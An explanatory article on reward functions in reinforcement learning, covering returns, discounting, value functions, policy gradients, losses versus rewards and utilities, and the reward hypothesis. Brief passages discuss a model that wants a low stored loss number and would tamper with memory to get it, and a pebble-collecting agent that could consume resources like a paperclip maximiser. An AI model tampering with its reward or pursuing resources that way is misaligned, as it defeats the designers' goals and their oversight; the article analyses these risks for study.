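# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: whether all agents, including humans, need one, and what a reward signal does and does not specify

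## What is a reward function, and what could it mean to need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a number, called the reward, that rates how well things are going. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the game ends. A robot learning to walk might receive a number proportional to its forward motion at each instant. The field draws on psychologists' experiments with animals that learned from food and punishment, and on the mathematics of making decisions in sequence. Engineers now apply it to robots, games and language models, while psychologists and neuroscientists use many of the same equations to describe how people and other animals learn.

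Because the reinforcement learning framework applies so widely, one might think that anything that acts with a purpose, including a person, must have a reward function. Whether that is true depends partly on facts about brains and programs, and partly on what it means to "have" one.

### The loop and its vocabulary

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. If the latest observation contains everything about the past that affects the future, it fully describes the state, and the set-up is a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model.

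An office robot collects empty cans. Its controller distinguishes two states, battery high and battery low. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its charger. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, 0 for a trip to the charger, and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The rule that assigns these rewards is the reward function. The reward signal is the sequence of numbers the function produces as the robot works, perhaps 1, 0, 1, −3 on a given day.

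The robot's policy, not its reward function, specifies when to recharge. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, part of the robot's policy might be "when the battery is low, recharge with probability 0.9 and search with probability 0.1." The policy alone determines what the agent does, and every other component affects behavior only through the policy.

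A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, so the theory needs a way to add rewards up. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from time t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. The formula adds up all the rewards from now on, multiplying each one by γ once for every step of waiting.

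Suppose that option A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while option B gives 0 now and 2 one step later. With γ at 0.9, A has a return of 1 and B has a return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so B is better. With γ at 0.4, A still has a return of 1 but B's falls to 0.8, so A is better. The switch comes at γ = 0.5. The rewards are the same throughout, so the reward function alone does not determine which option is better. That also depends on how the rewards are added up.

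Murphy uses the discount factor, γ, for two purposes. First, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Second, it favours speed. With γ at 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that everything stops at the next step, so an agent with γ at 0.95 plans as if it had about 20 steps left. A task that looks well specified can go wrong without discounting. If a maze-running robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, an undiscounted escape after an hour of wandering scores as well as a quick one, so the robot has no reason to improve. Either discounting or a reward of −1 for every step in the maze fixes this.

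The last term is the value function, the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E(Gₜ | sₜ = s, policy π)

The E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. A companion function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. A small example shows how reward differs from value. An agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid, with γ at 0.9, and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One special square gives a reward of 10 but moves the agent to the bottom edge, where bumps are frequent and the value is −1.3. The special square's value is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its reward. Another square gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to the middle of the grid, where the value is slightly above zero, so this square's value is 5.3, which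 is more than its reward.

Rewards simply arrive; the agent has to estimate values from experience. A common method corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state and η is a small step size. The quantity in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. If the agent values a state at 5, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state it values at 6, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. With η = 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14. Over many such updates, the values of early states can come to reflect a reward that arrives only at the end of a task, which helps the agent choose its first actions.

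### Where the reward is computed

The usual textbook diagram has an arrow marked "reward" running from the environment to the agent. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* uses the same arrangement and treats reward as part of the perception that the environment generates. The agent's goal is then in a sense always the same, to get as much reward as it can, so testing it on a new task only requires defining a new environment.

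The usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which the environment sends the agent its reward, fits animals poorly. Sugar, for example, is a molecule, and it is rewarding because of what happens in the nervous system of the animal that eats it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the diagram "seriously misleading" for anyone relating it to animals, and they split the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the skin. The internal environment consists of the bodily systems, including the dopamine system, that produce the reward signal and pass it to the agent. The agent is only the part that receives the signal, learns and decides, so on this account all of an animal's reward signals come from inside its body but outside the agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues also place muscles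 in the internal environment, and therefore label the agent's output "decisions" rather than "actions". They also distinguish rewards, which to a psychologist are objects or events such as food, from reward signals, which neurons produce.

Reinforcement learning treats the reward calculation as part of the agent's environment, because anything the agent cannot change at will belongs there. This boundary depends on what the agent controls, not what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its reward is calculated and still face a hard problem, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. The reward calculation has to stay outside the agent's control because it sets the task, and an agent that could give itself any reward it liked would have no task left.

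The rule still leaves some choice about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. A model of a driver can treat the actions as movements of the wheel and pedals, as muscle twitches, or as choices of destination. In the opening diagram of Murphy's book, the agent computes rewards internally by comparing its own state with its goal. A few pages later, in the definition of a Markov decision process, the environment sends the rewards. The two passages are consistent because they put the boundary in different places.

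According to *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), moving the boundary between agent and environment generally changes the optimal values, the Q of the best possible policy. Yet once an engineer has fixed the family of functions that a program uses to approximate values, many existing algorithms behave the same way wherever an observer draws the boundary. The boundary can still affect whether theoretical guarantees apply, because proofs that an algorithm will succeed often assume that the chosen family can represent the optimal values. That assumption may hold under one boundary and fail under another, for the same program on the same problem.

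So whether reward comes from inside or outside the agent is largely a matter of convention, but who or what wrote the reward function is a substantive question. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) observes that a human usually programs an artificial agent's reward function by hand, as a function from the agent's observations and actions to numbers. He doubts that reinforcement learning can work in the real world if every new environment requires this. Nobody programs a reward function for a wild animal. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield treat this as an open problem for reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour, and review theories in which animals track the gap between their current and desired internal states.

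### Three claims in one sentence

"Every agent needs a reward function" can mean that every agent contains one, which it computes or consults when it acts or learns (a built-in reward). It can mean that a reward shaped every agent during some period of learning, whether or not that reward still exists (a training reward). Or it can mean only that an observer can always find a reward function that describes the agent's behaviour, whether or not anything computes it (an as-if reward).

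An agent can have a reward function in one sense but not in another. An old hand-written chess program scores a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and uses those scores to search through possible moves, though it was never trained with rewards. A dog that learned to sit for biscuits, and still sits now that the biscuits have stopped, learned the habit through a reward rule that was in its trainer's head. A thermostat neither learned from rewards nor computes any, yet an observer can describe it as maximising how close the room is to 20 degrees.

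The dog may of course have a reward function of its own, somewhere in its brain, that made biscuits worth sitting for. For a case with no such complication, consider a very small learning program with two buttons. It stores one number per button, a preference H, and presses the button with the higher preference more often. After pressing button a it makes the change

H(a) ← H(a) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(a))

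where α is a step size, r̄ is the average of past rewards and π(a) is the current probability of pressing a. The other button's preference moves the opposite way. Say both preferences start at 0, α is 0.1, r̄ starts at 0, and the first press, on the left button, brings a reward of 1. The left preference rises to 0.05, the right one falls to −0.05, and the chance of pressing left goes from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. After enough presses the program chooses the better button nearly every time. The engineer can then switch off both the reward and the learning, and the behaviour stays. The preferences left behind are not a record of reward, either: adding 1,000 to both of them would change nothing. Reward shaped this program completely, and the finished product does not contain a reward function.

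An agent's built-in reward function can also differ from the standard by which it was selected. Singh, Lewis and Barto showed this in a simulation where agents lived for 75,000 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness, which stood in for reproductive success, went up by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, let agents learn from each, and measured the resulting fitness. Many reward functions produced higher fitness than the best one based only on hunger, and all of these penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, however, agents ended up with low fitness. The experiment does not test whether an agent needs a built-in reward function, because every agent had one.

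As-if rewards are much easier to find. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, an essay on whether intelligent systems must have goals, shows how to construct a utility function for any policy. A utility function is a relative of the reward function that scores whole histories. This one assigns 1 when the agent does what its policy dictates after a given history, and 0 when it does anything else. Every agent, however aimless, perfectly maximises the function built from its own policy, so we learn nothing about what is inside an agent from the fact that it can be described this way.

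These three senses are easy to confuse because the same sentence expresses all of them. A good way to tell them apart is to change the reward function and see what happens to the behavior. If we reverse the scores in the hand-written chess program, so that a loss counts as best, it will start playing to lose on its next move. If the trainer changes the rule about biscuits after the training is over, the dog will keep sitting until someone trains it again. If the observer rewrites the description of the thermostat, the heating will come on exactly when it did before.

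None of the three amounts to wanting reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on what training does to an agent, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather have the reward for eating pizza than the pizza. By that definition, an agent could be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward. The chess program shows that an agent can also represent reward explicitly without being a reward optimizer. It uses its scores to choose every move, but no move would raise the score without winning the game, so its play could not reveal whether it was pursuing the score or the win.

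## How does a reward differ from a loss, a cost and a utility?

Control engineers score behaviour with costs, most of machine learning uses losses, and economists and philosophers write about utilities. People often use these words interchangeably with "reward". This is harmless for a cost, which is a reward with a minus sign. But a loss and a utility are functions of different things, and confusing them with a reward leads to mistakes about what a reward can do.

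### Cost

In control theory, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for things such as aircraft and power grids, engineers usually assign a cost to every step and look for the actions that minimise the total. They would turn the can-collecting robot's rewards of 1, 0 and −3 into costs of −1, 0 and 3. Flipping every sign turns the largest total into the smallest, so the behaviour that collects the most reward also has the lowest cost.

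Bertsekas (2019), in *Exact Dynamic Programming*, gives a list of translations for readers who know only one of the two vocabularies. An agent is a controller, an environment is a system, and the reward of a stage is the opposite of the cost of a stage. The central equation of his field is

J\*(x) = min over u of [ g(x, u) + J\*(next state) ]

Here x is the state, u is the action, g is the cost of this step, and J\* is the lowest total cost from a state to the end of the task. Suppose a van can travel through either of two depots. The road to the first depot costs 2 and the rest of the trip costs 5, while the road to the second costs 4 and the rest costs 1. The totals are 7 and 5, so the van takes the second road. Written as rewards, the totals are −7 and −5, and the van takes the same road because −5 is larger.

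Bertsekas's term "cost function" can mislead readers because it refers to J, the total cost from a state onward, which corresponds to a value function. The counterpart of a reward function is g, which he calls the "cost per stage". The symbols differ too. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, traces the s, a and r of reinforcement learning to the mathematician Richard Bellman's work on Markov decision processes, while Bertsekas's books use the classical notation of optimal control. The name "reinforcement learning" also depends on the choice of sign. According to *Terminology*, a short note on the field's vocabulary, a good action under a reward model seems to bring positive reinforcement, and researchers who had started from costs might have called the subject "cost-based learning".

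### Loss

Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of error in statistics and machine learning, dates the statistical sense of "loss" to 1939, when Abraham Wald wrote about errors in industrial production whose cost could be measured in money. In machine learning, a loss measures the gap between a model's output and the desired output, and training uses it to adjust the model's parameters.

Losses are standard in supervised learning, where the learner gets examples that pair an input with the right output. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give two common losses. For a task such as recognising letters, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For predicting a quantity, the loss is usually the square of the error, so if a model predicts a profit of 7 from a customer who brings in 10, the loss is 9.

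Once an engineer has chosen the examples, the average loss depends only on the model's parameters, so we can write it as L(θ), where θ (theta) stands for all the parameters. The program has the whole formula for L, which is usually smooth, so it can calculate, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and training changes the parameters in many small steps in the opposite direction.

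A reward function, unlike a loss, does not take the policy's parameters θ as an input. The can robot's reward depends on what happens in the office, so two robots with different policies get the same reward of 1 for picking up the same can. The closest thing to a loss in reinforcement learning is the negative of the expected return, J(θ), which is the average return that a policy with parameters θ collects. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in a one-step task the expected return is a definite function of a network's parameters, but that this function is not available to the learner, which can only sample it by acting and receiving rewards.

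### Evaluative and instructive feedback

A reward rates the action the learner took but does not show which action would have been best, whereas a label in supervised learning gives the right answer whatever the learner answered. Researchers call rewards evaluative feedback and labels instructive feedback. Gureckis, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, compares evaluative feedback to school grades. A child who calls a bird a dog and hears "No, that's a bird" has been given the right answer. A student who gets a low test grade knows that something went wrong but cannot work out the right answers from the grade.

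Barto and Dietterich use the example of someone walking with a mobile phone in search of a better signal. Each reading measures the signal at her current spot but doesn't show where the best spot is or which direction to walk, so she has to explore. She also can't recognise the best spot when she reaches it, because she would need to know how it compares with all the others. By contrast, someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop as soon as she finds the name.

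One could try to turn the phone problem into a loss problem by defining the loss at a spot as its shortfall from the best one:

L(x) = R(x\*) − R(x)

where R is the signal strength and x\* is the best location. The definition is sound, but, as Barto and Dietterich observe, the learner cannot measure this loss without knowing x\*, and a learner that knows x\* has no more need of the loss.

Engineers accept evaluative feedback because it is much easier to get than labels. Labels require someone who knows what to do in most situations, and Gureckis remarks that anyone who has such a source has already solved the learning problem. Evaluation can be as easy as counting how many toys a robot has put away. For some tasks, it is the only feedback available. A panel of readers can score a machine-written novel, but there is no correct novel to serve as the label, and nobody has a formula for the slope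 of the panel's score.

### The policy gradient

How can a program improve its parameters when it has no formula for how they affect its reward? The answer that Williams published in 1992 underlies much of today's reinforcement learning, and the simplest case takes only a few lines. An agent chooses one action a, with probability π(a), and receives the reward r(a). Its expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a)

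where the sum runs over all the actions. Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to θ. The reward does not contain θ, so it behaves as a constant:

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The agent needs only the slope of its own policy, which it can calculate, and not the slope of the reward. But it still cannot calculate the sum directly, because the sum includes the reward for every action and the agent sees only the reward for the action it took.

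An identity from school calculus removes the obstacle. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), and therefore ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a). Putting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[ r(a) ∇log π(a) ]

The sum now weights each action's term by the probability that the agent takes that action, so it is an average over the agent's own behaviour, which the agent can estimate by acting. After each action, the agent receives a reward r and moves its parameters a small distance in the direction r ∇log π(a). A single move may reduce the expected reward, but the average move is in a direction that increases it. Williams proved this for a family of algorithms he named REINFORCE.

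Longer tasks work in the same way. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in the company's Spinning Up documentation, starts from the probability of an entire run τ of states and actions:

P(τ) = ρ(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, Π means "multiply over all steps", and P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the chance that the world moves to the next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum contain θ, so all the others have a gradient of zero. What remains is

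∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where R(τ) is the total reward of the run. The workings of the world have dropped out of the formula, so the learner needs neither a model of the world nor a formula for the reward.

Two refinements reduce the noise in the estimate without changing its average. The first is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot have caused earlier ones. The other is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action chosen. Subtracting it is harmless because the average of ∇log π(a) is zero:

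Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

### A label and a reward at work on the same policy

Suppose a network chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities by dividing e to the power of each logit by the sum of all three such powers. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the slope of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to action a's own logit and −π(j) with respect to the logit of any other action j.

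Suppose first that the network gets a label that marks action 3 as the right answer. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log π(3), which is about 1.61 here. Its gradient on the three logits is (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). Training steps against the gradient, so it lowers the first two logits and raises the third, without the network having to try action 3 first.

Without the label, the network samples action 1 and receives a reward of 0.4. The policy-gradient step is 0.4 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), or (0.2, −0.12, −0.08), which makes action 1 more likely. Subtracting a baseline of 0.6 from the same reward gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The step then reverses direction, becoming (−0.1, 0.06, 0.04), and makes action 1 less likely.

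Both versions are still correct on average. If the other actions also have rewards, say 0.6 for action 2 and 1.1 for action 3, the average reward under the present policy is 0.6.

| Action sampled | Probability | Reward | Step with no baseline | Step with a baseline of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | (0.2, −0.12, −0.08) | (−0.1, 0.06, 0.04) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | (−0.3, 0.42, −0.12) | (0, 0, 0) |
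| 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | (−0.55, −0.33, 0.88) | (−0.25, −0.15, 0.4) |
| Average | | 0.6 | (−0.1, 0, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0, 0.1) |

Without a baseline, half of all samples strengthen action 1, the worst action, and the agent relies on rare samples of action 3 to make up for it. The baseline makes the steps smaller and prevents any sample from strengthening action 1. The two-button program described earlier used this rule, with its average past reward as the baseline.

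Williams notes that his theorem holds equally for every permitted baseline, so it can't be used to choose between them. Experiments convinced him, however, that a baseline that tracks recent rewards can greatly speed up learning. He also warns that updates can point in the right direction on average without leading to the best policy. For example, one simple two-action algorithm in the family always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action.

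### A "loss" that does not measure performance

Machine-learning software expects a loss to minimise, so programmers of policy-gradient methods give it one:

loss = −(average of log π(a | s) × weight)

The weight is the return that followed the action, or that return minus a baseline. The gradient of this loss is exactly the negative of the policy gradient when it is evaluated at the current parameters, with data freshly collected under them. OpenAI warns that it otherwise differs from a normal loss. The data depend on the parameters, because a different policy would have taken different actions, and the value of the loss does not approximate the expected return.

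In the three-action example, suppose the data consist of one sample of action 1, with its reward of 0.4 and no baseline. The "loss" is −0.4 × log 0.5, or about 0.28. If the software keeps minimising it on that same sample, the probability of action 1 approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero, its lowest possible value, while the expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With the baseline, the weight is −0.2, and the loss falls towards minus infinity as the probability of action 1 approaches zero. OpenAI says that "the loss function means nothing" and advises watching the average return instead.

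The same program often also contains a genuine loss. Many methods use a value network, which predicts returns, as the baseline and train it to reduce the squared error of its predictions. A guide to training from walkinglabs cautions that a fall in this value loss means the predictions have improved, but the behaviour may not have. For example, an agent that always fails, and predicts this correctly, has a value loss of zero.

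### Where the line blurs

Anyone can turn a supervised task into a reward task by giving more reward for a smaller loss. Barto and Dietterich add that it is not clear why one would want to, since the new task is harder. Next-word prediction, the task on which language models first train, shows how much harder it is. Let the three actions be possible next words, with word 3 the one that comes next in the text. Training on the label produces the step (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) every time. Suppose instead that the model samples a word and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it does not. Four times out of five it picks another word, gets no reward and, with no baseline, makes no update. One time in five it picks word 3 and makes the same step as before. The average step therefore has the same direction as the label's but one-fifth of its length, and that fraction is smaller when the model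 is less likely to pick the right word.

Williams reports simulations of this kind, in which networks faced supervised tasks but received only rewards. They often succeeded only with a carefully chosen reward function, because the more obvious choices tended to have severe false maxima, points where every small change lowers the reward although much better solutions exist elsewhere. Even when learning worked, it was very slow.

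Maximising reward is exactly equivalent to minimising cross-entropy if the model's action is instead its whole set of predicted probabilities, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. This reward behaves like a loss in every way that matters for learning, because it is a known, smooth formula whose slope the training algorithm can calculate without trying out different actions.

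The policy-gradient "loss" also turns into ordinary imitation with one change. If the words come from a human text instead of from the model, and every weight is 1, the formula becomes the cross-entropy. The same line of code can therefore serve for imitation and for reinforcement learning, and the difference lies in who chose the actions. (Whether a model that has only learned to imitate text counts as an agent is a separate matter.)

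Whether the learner or someone else chose the actions it learns from can make a large practical difference. Barto and Dietterich imagine a program that learns to steer by copying an expert driver. Its loss averages its errors over the situations the expert gets into. The program could agree with the expert in 99.99 per cent of them but make its one mistake when its right-hand wheels are at the edge of the road. It would then leave the road, where the expert never went, and nothing in its training would cover what to do next. A program that learns by reward drives for itself, gets a large penalty when it crashes, and can learn to keep away from the edge. Barto and Dietterich conclude that, in general, a reward task cannot be converted into a supervised one, even with a perfect teacher. An early self-driving project called ALVINN reduced this problem by adding artificial training examples in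 which the car had strayed far from its lane.

Other methods mix the two sorts of feedback. When a learner updates its value for a state towards r + γV(s′), it treats that sum as a label, although V(s′) is its own estimate. Engineers who tune language models often train a second network to predict human ratings, which is a supervised task with a loss, and then use that network's output as a reward. An engineer who has a smooth model of the world can also send gradients through it, and Williams mentions successful work of this kind from 1990. Reinforcement learners usually cannot differentiate through the world, but this limit is not part of the definition of a reward.

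### Four usages of "loss" in AI

In discussions of AI safety, people use the word "loss" for at least four things:

- The physical loss is the series of calculations that a computer carries out during training and that changes the model's parameters.
- The mathematical loss is the idealised function about which theorists prove theorems.
- The loss as a goal is what people have in mind when they ask for a loss function that is "aligned with" or "represents" something they want, such as good novels.
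- The loss as a desire is what people have in mind when they say that a model "wants to minimise its loss".

The physical and mathematical usages draw little objection, but critics object to treating a loss as a goal. They argue that if someone announced a loss function aligned with writing good novels, this could mean that a program can get a low loss only by having written a good novel, that good novels are the minimum in some idealised version of the problem, or that training with this loss would produce a program that writes good novels. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so the critics recommend describing the desired program directly and then explaining why a particular training process would produce it.

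Saying that a model wants a low loss is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the model wants a low number in the computer memory that stores the loss, or that it wants its predictions to match the data. Only the first would give it a motive to tamper with the memory.

Defenders of the older way of talking have several replies, one of which uses noughts and crosses to show that a reward can capture what somebody wants. For a person who wants X to win in as few turns as possible, the reward is +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won, and 0 on every other turn. The example works only with a discount factor below 1, because without one the reward function doesn't capture the preference for speed, as with the maze-running robot.

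Another reply is that it helps to know whether bad behaviour would get a high loss. If it would, training tends to correct the behaviour, given enough time, and the remaining worries are that the training process fails or that a disaster happens before the correction. A low loss across many varied training situations is also some reason to expect a low loss in new ones. A third defence is that a project can fail in two different ways. The reward function may reward the wrong behaviour, or it may reward exactly the right behaviour and the agent still ends up with the wrong motive. In the second case, scoring the same behaviour by a different rule would only make things worse, and on this view it is fair to say that "the reward represents what the designer wants".

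These replies show that calling a loss a goal can have a clear meaning. A reward function captures a goal if the policies with the highest return are the ones the designer wants, and for noughts and crosses the designer can check this before training a program. The critics are right that passing this check does not show how a trained program will behave in unfamiliar situations, let alone what, if anything, it wants.

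### Utility

Whereas a reward function scores a single step, a utility function scores a whole history, and preferred histories get higher numbers. (When chance is involved, the sizes of the gaps matter as well, under conditions set out in a classic theorem.)

The return assigns a number to a whole history, so every reward function, together with a discount factor γ, defines a utility function over histories. The reverse does not always hold. Suppose a traveller has two days to fill, each with either the beach or the museum, and would rather have the beach and then the museum than the same thing twice. A utility function can assign 10 to that plan and 4 to each of the repeats. A reward function that gives b for any day at the beach and m for any day at the museum cannot reproduce this preference. For the mixed plan to beat two days at the beach, b + γm must be greater than b + γb, so m must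 be greater than b. For it to beat two days at the museum, b + γm must be greater than m + γm, so b must be greater than m. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. A reward function can reproduce the preference if the reward can depend on what happened the day before, for instance because the state includes a record of it.

Adding 2 to the utility of every history leaves all the comparisons between histories the same, but adding 2 to the reward at every step can change the best behaviour, because longer histories collect more of the extra reward. For example, the maze robot's reward would go from −1 to +1 per step, and it would do best by never leaving the maze.

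A reward signal also has to reach the learner to teach it anything, whereas a utility function can cover events the agent will never observe. A parent may want her children to do well after her death, and that preference can guide what she puts in her will, but a reward signal sent after she dies could not teach her anything.

Some alignment researchers go further and deny that reward is a kind of utility. They say a reward changes an agent's parameters and does not express how good anything is. The three-action example partly supports them, since the same reward of 0.4 strengthened action 1 without a baseline and weakened it with one. But the average step was the same in both cases, and it pointed towards a higher expected return. Expected return does rank policies from better to worse, and an engineer can use that ranking to decide which of two finished programs is better, even if neither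 program contains the ranking or would use it to choose.

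## Which goals can be written as a reward to be maximised?

With a fixed discount factor, no reward for single days could express the traveller's wish to go to the beach first and the museum second. Yet much of reinforcement learning assumes that a reward can express any goal. Since 2021, researchers have proved theorems about when that assumption holds and which kinds of goal a reward may fail to express.

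### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports Sutton's view that maximising the expected sum of a reward is a good way to think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) reads the hypothesis in two ways. It could be advice to researchers, who might make the fastest progress by working on problems with one reward. Or it could be the claim that one reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. A theorem could settle this claim, but not whether the advice is good.

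In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup suggested a more ambitious thesis, that we can understand intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles, and invent technology for collecting them.

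The reward hypothesis is about which goals can be written as rewards, while "reward is enough" is about which abilities an agent can gain by maximising reward. Either could be true without the other. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become highly intelligent even if some other goals cannot be written as rewards. It might also be possible to write every goal as a reward, but agents might learn very little from some of those rewards.

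TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the bolder thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The charge has some force, because proponents could blame any failure on an environment that was too simple. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains abilities such as perception and language, and traces the idea to economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a scalar reward could account for learning and imitation, but not for the full range of human social life and language. They also find the pebble collector alarming, which closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which an AI uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

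### Goals as preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes Sutton's original hypothesis precise. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, in order. Because chance affects most histories, the preferences must also cover lotteries, which give each possible history a probability. For example, a commuter who chooses between two routes is choosing between two lotteries over journeys. Every policy produces such a lottery in a given environment. One policy is better than another if its lottery is always preferred once the histories are long enough.

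The theorem starts from four axioms of rational preference. Suppose a shopper likes chocolate best, then apples, then bananas.

- **Completeness:** For any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent. She may like an apple and a pear equally, but she cannot simply have no view about how they compare.
- **Transitivity:** Her preferences do not go round in circles. Since she prefers chocolate to an apple and an apple to a banana, she also prefers chocolate to a banana.
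- **Independence:** Mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better. If a coin toss gives her chocolate on tails, she would still rather have an apple than a banana on heads.
- **Continuity:** There is always a break-even point. At some probability of winning chocolate, with a banana as the consolation prize, she is indifferent between the gamble and a certain apple.

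In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function represents them, with the utility of a lottery equal to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct such a function. If chocolate has a utility of 1 and a banana 0, an apple that is as good as a 70 per cent chance of chocolate and a 30 per cent chance of a banana has a utility of 0.7. A fair coin toss between chocolate and an apple then has a utility of 0.85.

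### From a utility to a reward

These four axioms already give us a reward. Let u be the utility of a history, and let the reward for each new event be the amount by which it raises that utility:

r(event, given history h) = u(h followed by the event) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty one, because the utilities in between cancel. The traveller's mixed plan had a utility of 10, and each plan that repeated an activity had 4. Suppose also that a single day of either activity has a utility of 2 and that taking no holiday has a utility of 0. A museum visit on the second day then earns a reward of 10 − 2 = 8 after a day at the beach, but 4 − 2 = 2 after a day at the museum. The first day earns 2 in either case, so the total rewards are 10 and 4, which match the plans' utilities.

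The drawback is that the reward depends on the whole history. If one of ten possible events happens each day, there are ten billion ten-day histories, and the reward function may need to distinguish all of them. Bowling and colleagues point out that a real agent and an outside observer may both lack the memory to calculate such a reward. A Markov reward needs only a discount factor and one number for each of the ten events.

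Adding a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, guarantees a Markov reward. Under this axiom, putting the same event t before each of two lotteries, A and B, multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

Suppose a woman likes a comedy more than a documentary and will toss a coin to decide which to see. The cinema shows ten minutes of adverts before only one of the films. If γ is 1, she does not care which film has the adverts, because she has an even chance of sitting through them either way and delay does not matter to her. If γ is 0.9, delay matters a little. Suppose the comedy has a utility of 10, the documentary 2 and the adverts −1. Adverts followed by the comedy have a utility of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and adverts followed by the documentary have −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. The difference in utility between the films is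 therefore 8 without adverts and 7.2, or 0.9 × 8, with adverts before both.

Preferences do not come with numbers for their strength, so the formal axiom compares two lotteries instead:

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

Here t·A means "t and then A", and ~ means that the person is indifferent. Replacing each lottery with its utility and multiplying by 1 + γ gives

u(t·A) + γu(B) = u(t·B) + γu(A)

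Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone:

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

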